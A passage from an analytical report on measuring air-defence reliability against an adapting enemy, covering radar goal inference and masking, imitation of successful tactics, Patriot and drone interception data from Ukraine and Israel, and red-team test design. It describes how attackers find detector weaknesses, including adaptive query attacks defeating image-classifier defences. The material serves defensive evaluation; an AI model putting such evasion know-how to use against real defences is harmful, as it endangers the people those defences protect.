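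Learning may also be slow. In ordinary tracking of a fixed quantity, the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/n after n observations. Krishnamurthy describes a case of inverse filtering in which it falls in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so reducing the variance tenfold takes 1,000 times as many observations instead of ten times as many. This case shows how slow learning can be when one filter learns from another, but it assumes that the observer's filter passes its estimate back to the radar's filter. An enemy radar would not use that estimate, so the rate may not hold for a drone over a battery.

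Most methods that infer goals from behaviour need a complete set of recordings before they start. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that updates its estimate after every observation. It represents the goal with a neural network, so nobody has to guess the goal's form. The tests include a radar scenario and standard control problems, in which the method watches an expert program and learns to imitate it. With the expert's score set at 1, the method averaged 0.99 over training at balancing a pole on a cart, against 0.95 for the best rival. At driving an underpowered car up a hill it averaged 0.68 against 0.25, and at controlling a one-legged hopping robot the two were level at 0.80. Faster learning raises the average over training, and an enemy short of time would need to learn fast. But the method assumes that the expert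 has a goal, whereas Afriat's test checks for one. The method also needs a simulator to try out each guess.

The 2025 monograph also extends Afriat's test to several radars that may be dividing power among themselves. The target measures the total power that reaches it and a minimum for each radar, and the test checks whether any division of the total would fit a coordinated plan. Krishnamurthy gives no error rates for this version. If it worked in the field, an enemy could learn whether neighbouring batteries cover for one another or act alone.

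### Hiding the goal with slightly worse responses

Some of the same researchers have worked out how a radar could resist this inference. The radar deliberately departs from its best response, far enough to mislead the observer but not so far that it tracks badly. This can lower the score only slightly, because scores usually change slowly near the best response. In the consistent example, with the product as the utility, the best responses score 0.5. If the radar moves each response halfway towards (0.67, 0.67), the score falls by about 3%, to 0.486. Each response would then overrun the other probe's budget by 0.125 instead of 0.25. This overrun is the record's margin against a contradiction, so a small misreading is now more likely to produce one. Moving all the way lowers the score by 11%. The radar then responds identically to both probes, and the observer would probably infer, wrongly,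 that its utility favours equal amounts of both quantities whatever the probe.

In *Meta-Cognition*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) measured the trade-off in a simulation with 20 probes, three quantities and an observer with noisy readings. They gave the radar a second aim of confusing the observer and increased that aim's weight in steps. The observer's error in this table is the chance that the radar's true utility fails a test at the 5% level.

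| Weight on confusing the observer | Observer's error | Radar's loss of utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.008 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.050 |

The loss does not rise steadily, perhaps because the search for good responses can stop at one that is better than similar responses but not the best overall. The paper gives no units for the loss, so evaluators cannot convert it into the figures they would want, such as metres of tracking error or the number of missed drones.

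The masking may be weaker than the experiment suggests, for two reasons. First, the noise in the observer's readings had a standard deviation of about 0.45 (a variance of 0.2), while the three quantities in a response averaged at most 0.33, because every price was at least 1 and the budget was 1. An observer with errors that large would probably have struggled against an unmasked radar too. Second, the error rate refers only to the true utility. Afriat's test checks whether any utility fits the data, so an observer using it may still conclude that the radar has a consistent goal and recover a wrong one. That may serve the defender just as well, provided the enemy plans its raid around the wrong goal.

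*How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) gives a fuller treatment, with simulations using 50 probes and four quantities. How much the radar had to change depended heavily on its utility. For the same degree of masking, a radar whose utility was the sum of the squares of the quantities needed changes about a tenth as large as one whose utility was the sum of their square roots.

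In these simulations the radar receives all the probes before choosing any of its responses. A radar in the field has to respond to the first manoeuvre before it sees the later ones. It also has to know which objects are probes, or accept slightly worse tracking of every target, including armed ones. Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the observer doesn't know about the masking. An enemy that suspected masking could treat the recovered goal as a decoy and check it with a few cheap drones before committing to a raid. Pattanayak and colleagues describe this contest as a game in which the observer moves first, but leave it unsolved because it isn't guaranteed to have a single stable outcome.

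## How reliability changes over a campaign

To locate a threshold or infer a radar's goals, an enemy needs staff who plan probes and analyse reactions. It can also lower a defence's success rate without knowing either, by repeating whatever got through last time.

### Copying what gets through

The numbers in this example are invented. An enemy sends waves of drones against an air-defense battery, using two tactics. The battery stops 95% of the drones that use tactic A, an ordinary approach, but only 40% of those that use tactic B, a low and slow one. In the first wave of 100 drones, 95 use A and five use B, perhaps because a few crews set the wrong height. The battery stops 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 of the wave, or about 92%.

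On average, about eight drones get through, three of them using tactic B, so B accounts for 5% of the launches but 39% of the successes. If the next wave copies the successful drones in proportion, 39% of it uses B and the stop rate falls to 74%. Another round of copying raises B's share to 88%, and the stop rate falls to 46%. The enemy can do this without mapping where the defense fails or knowing why B works.

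Each wave multiplies the odds of B (its share divided by A's share) by the ratio of the two tactics' chances of getting through, which is 0.60/0.05 = 12. The defender therefore gains little time if B starts out rare. If one drone in 1,000 uses B at the start, the fall in reliability comes about two waves later. A battery that is better against A also loses its reliability faster, because fewer drones using A get through to obscure the pattern. If it stops A 99% of the time, the odds of B grow 60-fold with each wave.

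| Wave | 5% start with B | 0.1% start with B | 5% start with B, and the battery stops 99% of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 95% | 96% |
| 2 | 74% | 94% | 54% |
| 3 | 46% | 88% | 40% |
| 4 | 41% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 40% | 43% | 40% |

The model assumes that the enemy knows which drones got through and how each one flew. It also does not account for luck. In a first wave of 20 drones, only one would use B, and there is a 40% chance that the battery would stop it and leave the enemy with nothing to copy.

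The enemy may also copy tactics that succeeded by luck. If the B drones got through because their route happened to pass no battery, the next wave will follow the same route, and the overall stop rate will fall even though the detector works as well as ever. An evaluator must distinguish this from a decline in the detector's performance, because a better detector would not help.

### Adding corrections

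A defender who notices the fall will try to fix it. Suppose the enemy needs L days to find a weakness, and the defender's update time is then P days. During the L days the defence performs at its tested reliability, R₀. During the P days a share a of attacks uses the weakness, against which reliability is only Rₓ, so the success rate is R₀ − a(R₀ − Rₓ). After the correction, the enemy starts looking for another weakness. Averaged over the whole cycle,

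average reliability = R₀ − a(R₀ − Rₓ) × P/(L + P)

If a system has a tested reliability of 95% but only 40% against a tactic the enemy has learned, and the enemy uses that tactic in 80% of attacks, the success rate alternates between 95% and 51%. If the enemy needs 30 days to find each new tactic and the defender needs 45 to correct for it, the average success rate is 69%. Cutting the defender's time to 15 days raises the average to 80%. Keeping it at 45 days but tripling the enemy's search to 90 has the same effect, because for given success rates the average depends only on the ratio of the two times.

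The formula overstates the defender's success rate for two reasons. First, it gives every day the same weight, but an enemy that has found a weakness will probably attack more while it lasts. If the enemy launches three times as many attacks per day during the 15 bad days as during the 30 good ones, the share of attacks that the battery stops drops from 80% back to 69%. Second, the formula assumes that the enemy stops searching while it exploits a weakness. If the enemy keeps searching, and takes 30 days to find a weakness while the defender takes 45 to correct one, it will have found the next weakness before the correction arrives, and the success rate will stay at 51%.

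P is also easy to underestimate, because RAND's figure of days to weeks for a software patch does not include the time it takes to notice the problem.

### The Patriot and the Iskander

One of the most detailed campaign records is that of the Patriot, an American air defence system, against the Iskander-M, Russia's main ground-launched ballistic missile. The Iskander-M dives at several times the speed of sound, and the Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor has to hit it directly. The Ukrainian Air Force says none of its other systems can stop the missile, according to the Associated Press's *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026).

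In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37% in August to 6% in September, although Russia had launched fewer of them. The figures, which The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine's Patriot Defenses* relays, came from Ukrainian Air Force data. Officials described Iskander-Ms and Kinzhals, a related missile launched from aircraft, diving steeply or swerving just before impact. (A specialist newsletter's analysis, Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?*, dates the 6% to October. That must be a slip, because the Financial Times published its story on 2 October.)

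RUSI's *Iskander*, a 2025 commentary by Cranny-Evans and Kaushal, uses a longer record of launches and groups the year differently. It gives these rates for Iskander-Ms and the similar North Korean KN-23.

| Period in 2025 | Fired | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to the start of summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

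The two series are hard to reconcile because the Financial Times reports a collapse in September, which RUSI includes in the best period of the year. A rough calculation narrows the gap. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol IX*, a newsletter based on Air Force reports, counted 188 cruise and ballistic missiles in September, of which about a fifth, or roughly 38, were ballistic. If Ukraine intercepted 6% of those, it stopped about two. Subtracting September's ballistic launches and interceptions from RUSI's totals leaves about 65 interceptions from 141 launches between June and August, or 46%. That fits the 40–50% that Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol X* gives for the summer. It fits the Financial Times's 37% for August only if the combined rate for June and July was above 46%. The sources may also count different missiles.

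In RUSI's longer record, the success rate was already about 16% in the spring. Even if the September figure is right, then, the drop ended an unusually high summer rate. Someone who sees only August and September will conclude instead that a defence with an established success rate collapsed.

The averages also don't show how uneven the results were. Between June and September, Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of 50 attacks, and six engagements produced 52 of the 67 interceptions. In one of them it shot down 17 of 27 missiles, and in another all eight. Without those two engagements, the summer rate falls from 37% to 29%. Missiles in one attack face the same battery with the same stock of interceptors, so they are not the independent trials that the zero-failure test assumes. The 179 launches therefore provide much less information than 179 independent tests would.

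### Why the rate may have fallen

A steeper dive leaves the defenders less time to detect the missile, compute an intercept point and steer towards it. RUSI adds that the sideways force available to a missile grows with the square of its speed, so a missile that arrives twice as fast can turn with four times the force. The steeper dive reduces the missile's 500 km range, but Russia could accept that against many recent targets because they lay within 150–200 km of territory it controlled.

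However, the PAC-3 has hit test targets much faster than an Iskander-M on any trajectory. RUSI thinks the older PAC-2 GEM-T interceptor, which Ukraine also uses, may be easier to evade with sharp turns. Missile Matters doubts that turning is the main advantage, since a steeper dive may allow less sideways movement. It gives more weight to the lost reaction time.

Missile Matters suggests that Russian developers may have noticed that missiles on steeper paths got through more often, and then used those paths at scale. This would be an example of the imitation model, and it would need only new settings in the mission-planning software. But the newsletter has no evidence for this from the Russian side. Engineers could also have chosen a steeper dive from first principles, without observing any interceptions.

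The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in September to manoeuvres. The War Zone's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* quotes a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman who said in May that manoeuvring missiles make it harder for the Patriot's software to predict where to intercept them. The US Defense Intelligence Agency blamed similar changes for poor results in June, when Ukraine stopped one of seven missiles in an attack on the 28th. But Ukraine's best months of the year came at about the same time. If manoeuvres caused the fall in September, Russia must have changed them again or begun to use them much more widely.

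Better decoys are another possible explanation. The Iskander-M can carry six, and RUSI notes that an improved decoy would fit the reports of a software upgrade better than a new trajectory would, because the missile could already fly several paths. To fool the PAC-3's radar, Russian engineers would probably need to know something about how it processes signals, which they might have learned from earlier engagements or from intelligence. RUSI found no concrete evidence for this explanation.

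RUSI doubts that larger salvos are the cause, because Ukraine seems to do better when more Iskander-Ms arrive together. CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* examined earlier launches, from September 2022 to October 2024, when Ukraine stopped 84.1% of all missiles and drones. It found that the type of missile predicted the result much better than the number launched that day. The study can show only associations, because it lacked launch and target locations and could not fully account for changes in Ukraine's defences.

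The remaining explanations involve no change in the missile. Ukraine has only six to eight Patriot batteries, and Russia may have aimed more missiles at places without one, such as the area just behind the front. Ukraine also runs short of interceptors. When it first received the Patriot, it often fired two or three interceptors at each target, but Missile Matters estimates that Ukraine now usually fires one.

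Missile Matters gives a reported success rate of 60–70% for a single PAC-3 before the fall. At 65%, two independent shots stop a missile 88% of the time, so going from two shots to one would lower an overall rate of 37% only to about 27%. The shortage had also lasted for months, so it can't easily explain a sudden change in September.

Undefended targets could explain the entire fall in the overall interception rate from 37% to 6%. If 65% of engagements succeed, an overall rate of 37% implies that Ukraine engaged 57% of the missiles. The overall rate would fall to 6% if Ukraine engaged only 9% of them and its interceptors worked as well as before. It would also fall to 6% if Ukraine still engaged 57% but only about one engagement in ten succeeded. Ukraine publishes launches and interceptions but not attempts, so outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

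According to RUSI, the interception rate had already dropped to 15% over 2024 in places where Ukraine was known to have a Patriot launcher, such as Kyiv and Odesa. Undefended targets therefore can't account for the whole long-term decline, though a launcher may have been empty or out of position.

Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington confirmed to Roaten (2025), in *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences*, that changes to Russian missile trajectories had reduced interceptions. On 7 November, 132 days after the attack of 28 June, he said the manufacturers were working with Ukraine on a response, but he did not describe the correction as finished. In the invented example above, an update time of 132 days would lower the average from 69% to 59%.

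### Ballistic missiles in 2026

Welsch's monitor, which the German Konrad Adenauer Foundation publishes, gives a rate for most months since then. The table includes drones for comparison.

| Month | Ballistic missiles intercepted | Long-range drones intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 44% | 84% |
| September | Under 20% | 87% |
| October | 15% | 80% |
| November | 30% | 84% |
| December | 25% | 81% |
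| January 2026 | 40% | 83% |
| February | 30% | 87% |
| March | No monthly figure | 90% |
| April | 17% | 89% |
| May | 26% | 91.5% |
| June | 41% | 90.1% |
| July | 28% | 86.8% |

Welsch considers the data reliable but warns that monthly missile counts are approximate and that the true interception rates may be slightly higher. The rate for ballistic missiles also swings from month to month because the numbers are small. Russia launched only 48 in April, so one night of successful interceptions could have changed that month's rate by ten points or more.

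A correction that reached the field over the winter could explain the partial recovery by January, but so could new deliveries of interceptors. The evidence for shortages is stronger for the later falls. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI* (Welsch, 2026) links April's 17% to the American and Israeli war with Iran, which used up large numbers of Patriot interceptors. By August, the Associated Press estimated that the US stock had fallen by at least 65% from its level before that war.

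Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell even faster in the summer, from 44% in a major strike on 15 June to 17% on 2 July and zero on 6 July. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, reads this as a sign that interceptor stocks were running out. In the same strikes Ukraine stopped 95–100% of cruise missiles, which it can engage with other weapons, so its air defence as a whole had not failed.

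A new trajectory could also have defeated the Patriot without affecting the other defences. Welsch (2026) reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* that Russia had by then made the final dive much steeper. But the interception rate for the whole of July was 28%, so Ukraine must have intercepted a fair number after the 6th. A delivery of interceptors can raise the rate overnight, whereas a new trajectory should keep working until engineers correct for it.

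By the autumn, supply may explain nearly all of the low interception rate. *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (Axe, 2026) puts the October interception rate at 7%. The New Voice of Ukraine (2026), in *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*, reports 26 interceptions out of an estimated 331 launches in the 83 days between September and late November.

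The true interception rate may be slightly higher. The 331 launches include 83 hypersonic missiles, but the 26 interceptions seem to leave out Zircons, which are hypersonic. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) lists eight intercepted Zircons, and its *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists one more. Adding these nine raises the rate to about 11%.

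President Zelensky said Ukraine was receiving 12 Patriot interceptors a month. Even if every one had hit, they could have stopped only 10% of the roughly 120 missiles Russia was launching each month. At the earlier success rate of 65%, they would have stopped about eight. Ukraine counted eight stopped in September, 11 in October and seven in November. The match may be a coincidence, because the number of interceptors Ukraine fired is secret, but the results are consistent with the Patriot working as well per shot as it did before Russia changed its missiles. An evaluator who took 8% as the system's reliability would be measuring how many interceptors Ukraine received.

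### Drones over Ukraine

Ukraine's record against drones includes a long rise and two falls. Just under 100 long-range drones got past its defences in February 2025, compared with 1,077 in October. The interception rate fell from 87% in September to 80% in October, although Russia sent 6% fewer drones.

Welsch attributes part of Russia's success to better timing. He cites Ukrainian reporting that Russian forces continuously gathered information on where air defence systems were and how long they took to reload and prepare. An enemy can learn a reload time only by watching the system or obtaining its documents, so this is the clearest sign in the Ukrainian record of learning from reactions. How much this learning contributed to Russia's success is unknown. Russia also combined drones with missiles, routed missiles over crowded districts where the defenders could not safely shoot, and sent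 decoys, which made up about 40% of its drones in October.

Ukraine's interception rate then recovered from 80.2% in December to 90% in March, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). Ukraine's Defence Ministry credited the rise to new air defence systems and improvements to proven ones. The main addition was the interceptor drone, a small aircraft that chases and destroys larger drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55% between February and March and that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. The overall interception rate reached 91.5% in May, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), while Russia was launching more drones than in the winter.

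In the model, a correction can only return reliability to its tested level. Ukraine's new equipment raised the rate above its level of the previous autumn, even though the enemy was still adapting. A forecast that assumes reliability can only fall during a campaign would have missed this increase.

The interception rate fell a second time, from 90.1% to 86.8%, as Russia increased its launches of jet-powered drones from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July. One jet model, the Geran-4, flies roughly three times as fast as the propeller-driven Geran-2 and can fly much higher. Interceptor drones are only slightly faster than even the Geran-2, so a small error in predicting the flight path can cause a miss.

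The average could have fallen even if neither type of drone became harder to stop. If Ukraine's success rate against each type was the same in both months, combining the launches of jet drones with Welsch's totals gives rates of about 78% for jet drones and 91% for the rest. In that case, the average fell because jet drones went from 6% of launches to 31%. In terms of the earlier formula for campaign reliability, s(x) stayed fixed while the enemy changed the shares.

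The estimate is rough because the launch counts come from different sources. It may also overstate the July interception rate against jet drones. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) described rates of around 80% against jet drones as significant progress, and only some units had reached them by late October. If the July rate was below 78%, the rate against propeller drones must have been above 91%.

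Harasym and colleagues describe the jet drone as Russia's response to Ukraine's interceptors. Russia may well have used the drone more for that reason, but its designers can't have been reacting to the interceptors' successes in spring 2026. The Geran-4 was first sighted in summer 2025 and entered serial production in January 2026, before interceptor drones were working at scale. Speed helps against almost any air defence, so the designers didn't need to probe Ukraine's to know it would be useful.

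The monthly rate also depends on where Russia sends its drones. During the largest raids of June and early July, which mostly targeted Kyiv, Ukraine stopped 93–96% of drones, compared with 90.1% for June as a whole. If Russia switched from massed raids on the capital to scattered attacks on less protected regions, the monthly rate would fall without any battery performing worse.

Welsch finds that since 2025 Russia has usually kept each pattern of attack for one or two quarters before changing it. A defender who takes four months to make corrections would sometimes finish them just as the pattern changed. Some units needed about four months to reach 80% against jet drones, counting from the drones' first large-scale use in June.

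### Iranian missiles against Israel

Iranian missiles got past Israel's defences more often as the 12-day war of June 2025 went on. *Through Trial and Error, Iran Found Gaps in Israel's Storied Air Defenses*, by the Washington research group JINSA, puts the share that got through at 8% in the first half of the war and 16% in the second. In the most successful set of attacks, on 22 June, ten of 27 missiles hit Israel. If each missile had an independent 16% chance of hitting, ten or more of 27 would hit less than 1% of the time. Those attacks probably differed from the others in some way, even allowing for their selection as the most successful of many.

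JINSA credits trial and error, in which Iran changed its tactics and found gaps. Iran could have learned this way by varying its attacks and checking where the missiles landed, without observing the interceptors. But the defence was changing too. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) describes an Israeli system that performed impressively but under strain. It also reports an Israeli claim to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, so Iran may have altered its salvos partly because it had fewer launchers left.

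According to Ynet's *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war*, Mora Deitch, a data analyst at Tel Aviv University's Institute for National Security Studies, pointed out that the penetration figures don't separate failed interceptions from missiles that Israel deliberately let fall in open areas. If Israel had let eight more missiles in every 100 land harmlessly to save interceptors, the penetration rate would have doubled from 8% to 16% with no more failed interceptions.

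The change was larger when the two countries fought again in 2026. The Jerusalem Post, citing JINSA, reports that 3% of Iranian ballistic missiles hit populated areas in the first two weeks, and roughly 27% between 13 and 22 March. The increase came largely from cluster warheads, which release many small bombs. Israel has to hit these missiles above the atmosphere, before the warheads open, and relies on its Arrow-3 interceptors to do so.

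This account involves hardware, depletion and learning. A cluster warhead scatters its load, so a missile that would once have hit a single point, perhaps in a field, now has many chances to hit something in a town. Israel was reportedly choosing not to intercept some missiles, to conserve interceptors. JINSA believes that Iran noticed this and fired more cluster missiles as a result. If so, Iran was exploiting a decision to ration interceptors rather than a sensor's blind spot, and Israel would have needed more interceptors, not a software update, to remove the weakness.

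Iran also launched far fewer missiles as its hit rate rose. It fired over 430 ballistic missiles on the first day, and CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that its launches fell rapidly after the first four days. Firing 430 missiles at a 3% hit rate would produce about 13 hits, the same number as firing 48 at 27%.

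## Testing against an opponent that learns

Wartime records rarely show how much reliability a defence has lost to an enemy's learning, because shortages, new weapons and changes of target also affect the success rate. A test can hold those factors steady. Testers let a red team, a group that plays the enemy, probe the system, and then measure how often the system stops whatever the team chooses to send. Repeating the test with more or fewer probes allowed shows how quickly reliability falls as the enemy learns.

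### Running one campaign

For the notional battery guarding the power station, one campaign could run like this:

1. The testers decide what the red team knows at the start. It might have a sales brochure, or a captured unit to experiment on.
2. They decide which reactions it may observe, for example gunfire alone or gunfire and radar signals.
3. They set a probe budget, say 100 flights, and a limit on losses, say 30 drones.
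4. The red team probes until it reaches either limit or chooses to stop.
5. It writes down the tactics it would use in a raid, and in what proportions. It can't change them afterwards.
6. The testers fly those tactics in fresh engagements, say 20, on several days and against several crews, and count how many drones the battery stops.

The engagements in the last step have to be fresh because a red team can mistake luck for a weakness. Suppose the battery stops 70% of drones whatever tactic they use, and the red team tries 20 tactics three times each. There is a 42% chance that at least one tactic gets through all three times. Testers who counted those flights would report a weakness that doesn't exist. In new engagements, the battery would still stop about 70% of drones using that tactic. The testers also have to keep the new results from the red team, or the red team can use each scored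 engagement as another probe.

Few ranges allow a gun to fire live ammunition at every probe, so a referee may have to decide which drones the red team has lost. The referee can decide at random, using the loss rate from the earlier trial, in which 76 of 160 recognised drones were lost. The red team gets no more data from a drone after losing it.

### Reporting a curve

A campaign's result depends on how many probes the red team makes, so the testers need results for several probe counts. They can save flights by having each red team commit to tactics at several points in one long search. In the invented series below, ten red teams make 300 probes each and write down their tactics after 0, 10, 30, 100 and 300 probes. At each point the testers score 20 engagements per team. The battery stops 95% of drones from a team that has found nothing and 40% from a team that has found the battery's weakness.

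| Probes made | Teams that have found the weakness | Drones stopped, out of 200 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 10 | 179 | 90% |
| 10 | 2 of 10 | 168 | 84% |
| 30 | 4 of 10 | 146 | 73% |
| 100 | 6 of 10 | 124 | 62% |
| 300 | 9 of 10 | 91 | 46% |

If intelligence staff think the enemy can make 30 probes a month, the evaluator can expect about 73% after the first month and 62% a little after the third, provided nobody corrects the weakness. The row for zero probes separates what the enemy learns by probing from what it already knew. Here one team guessed the weakness from the brochure, so hiding the battery's reactions would not have stopped that team.

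After 100 probes, the battery stopped 95% of the drones from four teams and 40% of those from the other six, so the 62% average matches no team's result. A commander usually faces one enemy, which has either found the weakness or not, so the testers should report both rates and the share of teams that found the weakness.

The probe budgets should cover the range an enemy might plausibly need, which by the earlier counts is from six probes for a single clean threshold to 250 or more for a camera model.

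### Why 200 engagements count as 30

Each row of the table covers 200 engagements but only ten independent trials, one per campaign, because the 20 scored engagements in a campaign all depend on whether the red team has found the weakness. A team that has found it exploits it in all 20, and a team that has missed it exploits it in none.

Statisticians measure this with the within-campaign correlation, ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between campaigns. In the row for 100 probes, the variance between campaigns is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.55² = 0.073, and the total variance of a single engagement is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236, so ρ is about 0.3.

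With m engagements in each campaign, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7

The 200 engagements therefore carry as much information as 200/6.7, or about 30, independent engagements. An analyst who treated all 200 as independent would report 62% reliability with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 69%. An analyst who took the ten campaign results as the data would get an interval of roughly 42% to 82%. The second method is also simpler because it doesn't require a value for ρ, which can't be estimated well from ten campaigns.

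Adding engagements to each campaign barely helps. Running a thousand in each of the ten campaigns would give about as much information as 33 independent engagements. Spreading the original 200 engagements over 20 campaigns instead of ten raises the figure from 30 to 54, but every new campaign needs its own probes. At 100 probes per campaign, ten campaigns take 1,200 flights, including the scored ones, and 20 take 2,200. The ten-campaign design therefore takes about 40 flights for each independent engagement's worth of information. A programme used to passing a system on 59 flights will struggle to fund this, which is the main practical argument for doing much of the work in a simulator.

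### What a fixed attacker misses

Testing against a standard list of known attacks is easier, but it can mislead. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) measured by how much in *The Adaptive Arms Race*. They attacked a CIFAR-10 image classifier that returned only a label. The attacker had up to 5,000 queries to make the model give one chosen wrong label, and succeeded if the altered picture ended within a straight-line distance of 3 from the original. The starting distance averaged 20.

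The experiments used two attacks, HopSkipJump and BAGS, the second of which is a random search with built-in guesses about where to look. Each attack was run with its standard settings and in an adaptive version that had learned by trial and error how to adjust those settings in response to the model's answers. The defence looked for queries that resembled earlier suspicious ones and answered them with the model's second-choice label, so that the attacker would be misled without knowing it. Some versions of the defence were adaptive too.

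| Attacker | Defence | BAGS succeeds | HopSkipJump succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5% | 100% |
| Adaptive | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Fixed | 0% | 7% |
| Adaptive | Fixed | 93% | 85% |
| Standard | Adaptive | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | Trained earlier, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Trained earlier, then frozen | Adaptive | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | Adaptive, best run for the attacker | 5% | 23% |
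| Adaptive | Adaptive, best run for the defender | 0% | 1% |

An evaluator who tried only the standard attacks on the fixed defence would have reported that it stopped at least 93% of them. When the attackers adapted, it stopped only 7% and 15%. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 91.3% and 91.7% in every row, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished a model that the attacker always beat from one it never beat. The standard results also ranked the attacks wrongly, because HopSkipJump looked far stronger than BAGS, but BAGS did better against the fixed defence once both adapted.

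Blacklight, a published defence that also looks for similar queries, showed the same pattern. The standard attacks succeeded 0% and 15% of the time, and the adaptive ones 98% and 78%. An older attack designed to beat Blacklight succeeded only 1% and 50% of the time, but it relies on Blacklight openly rejecting suspicious queries, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had removed that signal.

The number of queries allowed also mattered. Against the undefended model, HopSkipJump's altered pictures were an average distance of 3.42 from the originals after 1,000 queries, just outside the limit, and 1.43 after 2,000. A test that stopped at 1,000 queries would have made the model look much safer than it was.

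These percentages need the same caution as the 200 engagements. Each comes from 100 test pictures, but all 100 faced the same trained attacker, which the researchers chose after up to 30 tuning trials. Statistically, that is close to one campaign with 100 engagements. The last two rows of the table come from an identical set-up, yet HopSkipJump succeeded 23% of the time in one run and 1% in the other. The limit of 5,000 queries applies to each picture separately and excludes the queries the attacker made during training. In a weapons test, those training queries would have to count either as probes or as prior knowledge.

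### Choosing the range, the red team and the rules

Testers can run hundreds of campaigns in a simulator, but a red team that learns will also learn the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated radar loses every drone that banks at exactly 30 degrees, the red team will find that out and report it as a weakness. RAND's patches worked when the researchers added them to images digitally but mostly failed on the real Jeep. A sensible compromise is to search for tactics in the simulator and then fly the chosen ones on a range, which takes perhaps 20 flights per tactic and no probing on the range. The flights catch false weaknesses, but the search still misses real ones that the simulator leaves out, so a few red teams should do all their probing on the range.

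Software makes a good red team for repeated campaigns because testers can wipe its memory between them. A human team that has found the low, slow band once will start there next time, so its second campaign is a poor measure of how long a new enemy would take. People are better at thinking of something to vary that nobody had listed, such as flying behind a flock of birds. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues distinguish this kind of invention from tuning known settings, and they considered invention too hard to automate at the time. Newer AI agents may have changed that. Testers should report results from people and from software separately, since an average of the two wouldn't represent any real opponent.

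Testers also have to decide whether the defender may update the system during the test. In the table above, whichever side adapted last usually won. BAGS beat the frozen defence 30% of the time, but never succeeded once the defence had retrained against that attack. If engineers may correct the software against the red team's tactics and then face the same tactics again, the system will probably get a high score that means very little, so the red team needs new probes after each update. A test with updates also provides the search time and update time for the correction-cycle formula.

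For a first test I would expect most programmes to keep the system frozen, because the curve is then easier to interpret.

### When the red team finds nothing

Suppose all ten red teams use up their 100 probes and the battery still stops 95% of their drones. The zero-failure formula applies here, with campaigns in place of flights. If 26% of such campaigns would find a weakness, ten in a row would find none about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that no more than about 26% of campaigns like these would succeed. If a successful campaign cuts reliability to 40%, average reliability across campaigns could still be as low as 81%. To lower the upper bound from 26% to 5%, the testers would need 59 campaigns that all failed to find a weakness.

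Even that claim covers only campaigns with the same starting knowledge, visible reactions and budget, and equally capable people. If a gap covers one in a thousand possible flights and there are no clues to where it is, ten teams making 50 random probes each would have a 61% chance of all missing it. An enemy making 3,000 random probes would have a 95% chance of finding it. When the teams find nothing, the evaluator learns how much effort failed to find a weakness, but an enemy may make a greater effort.

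A red team's failure to find a weakness may also mean that the team was no good. Testers can check this by giving the team a copy of the system with a planted weakness, such as a band of low, slow flight that the system misses. If the team can't find it within its budget, its failure to find anything in the real system is poor evidence that the system is sound.

### Signs that the test has gone wrong

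Many faults show up in the records if the testers log every probe in order and mix some ordinary flights in with the scored ones.

| Fault | What the data show |
|---|---|
| The red team learns the scored results | Reliability falls from the first scored engagement to the last |
| Red teams share notes, or the same people return | Later campaigns find the same weakness in fewer probes |
| Somebody leaks the design to the red team | Reliability is already low at zero probes, or the chosen tactic has no connection with the probes |
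| The red team follows a script | Its next probe is the same whether or not the last one drew a reaction |
| The simulator has a flaw | A tactic that works in the simulator fails on the range |
| The software, settings or crew changed midway | Results for the ordinary flights change as well |
| The crew can tell which flights count | The crew reacts faster to scored flights than to identical probes |
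| The largest budget is too small | The curve is still falling at its last point |
| The analyst treats engagements as independent | Campaign results vary far more than the stated error allows |

The last fault can be checked in the row for 100 probes. The campaigns' results there have a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, whereas chance alone would give about 11 if every campaign had faced the same 62% reliability.

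A flat curve is the hardest result to interpret. The system may have no weakness that the red team could exploit, its reactions may reveal nothing useful, or the red team may not have tried very hard. The planted weakness and the log of probes help distinguish between these explanations.

### What the Pentagon requires

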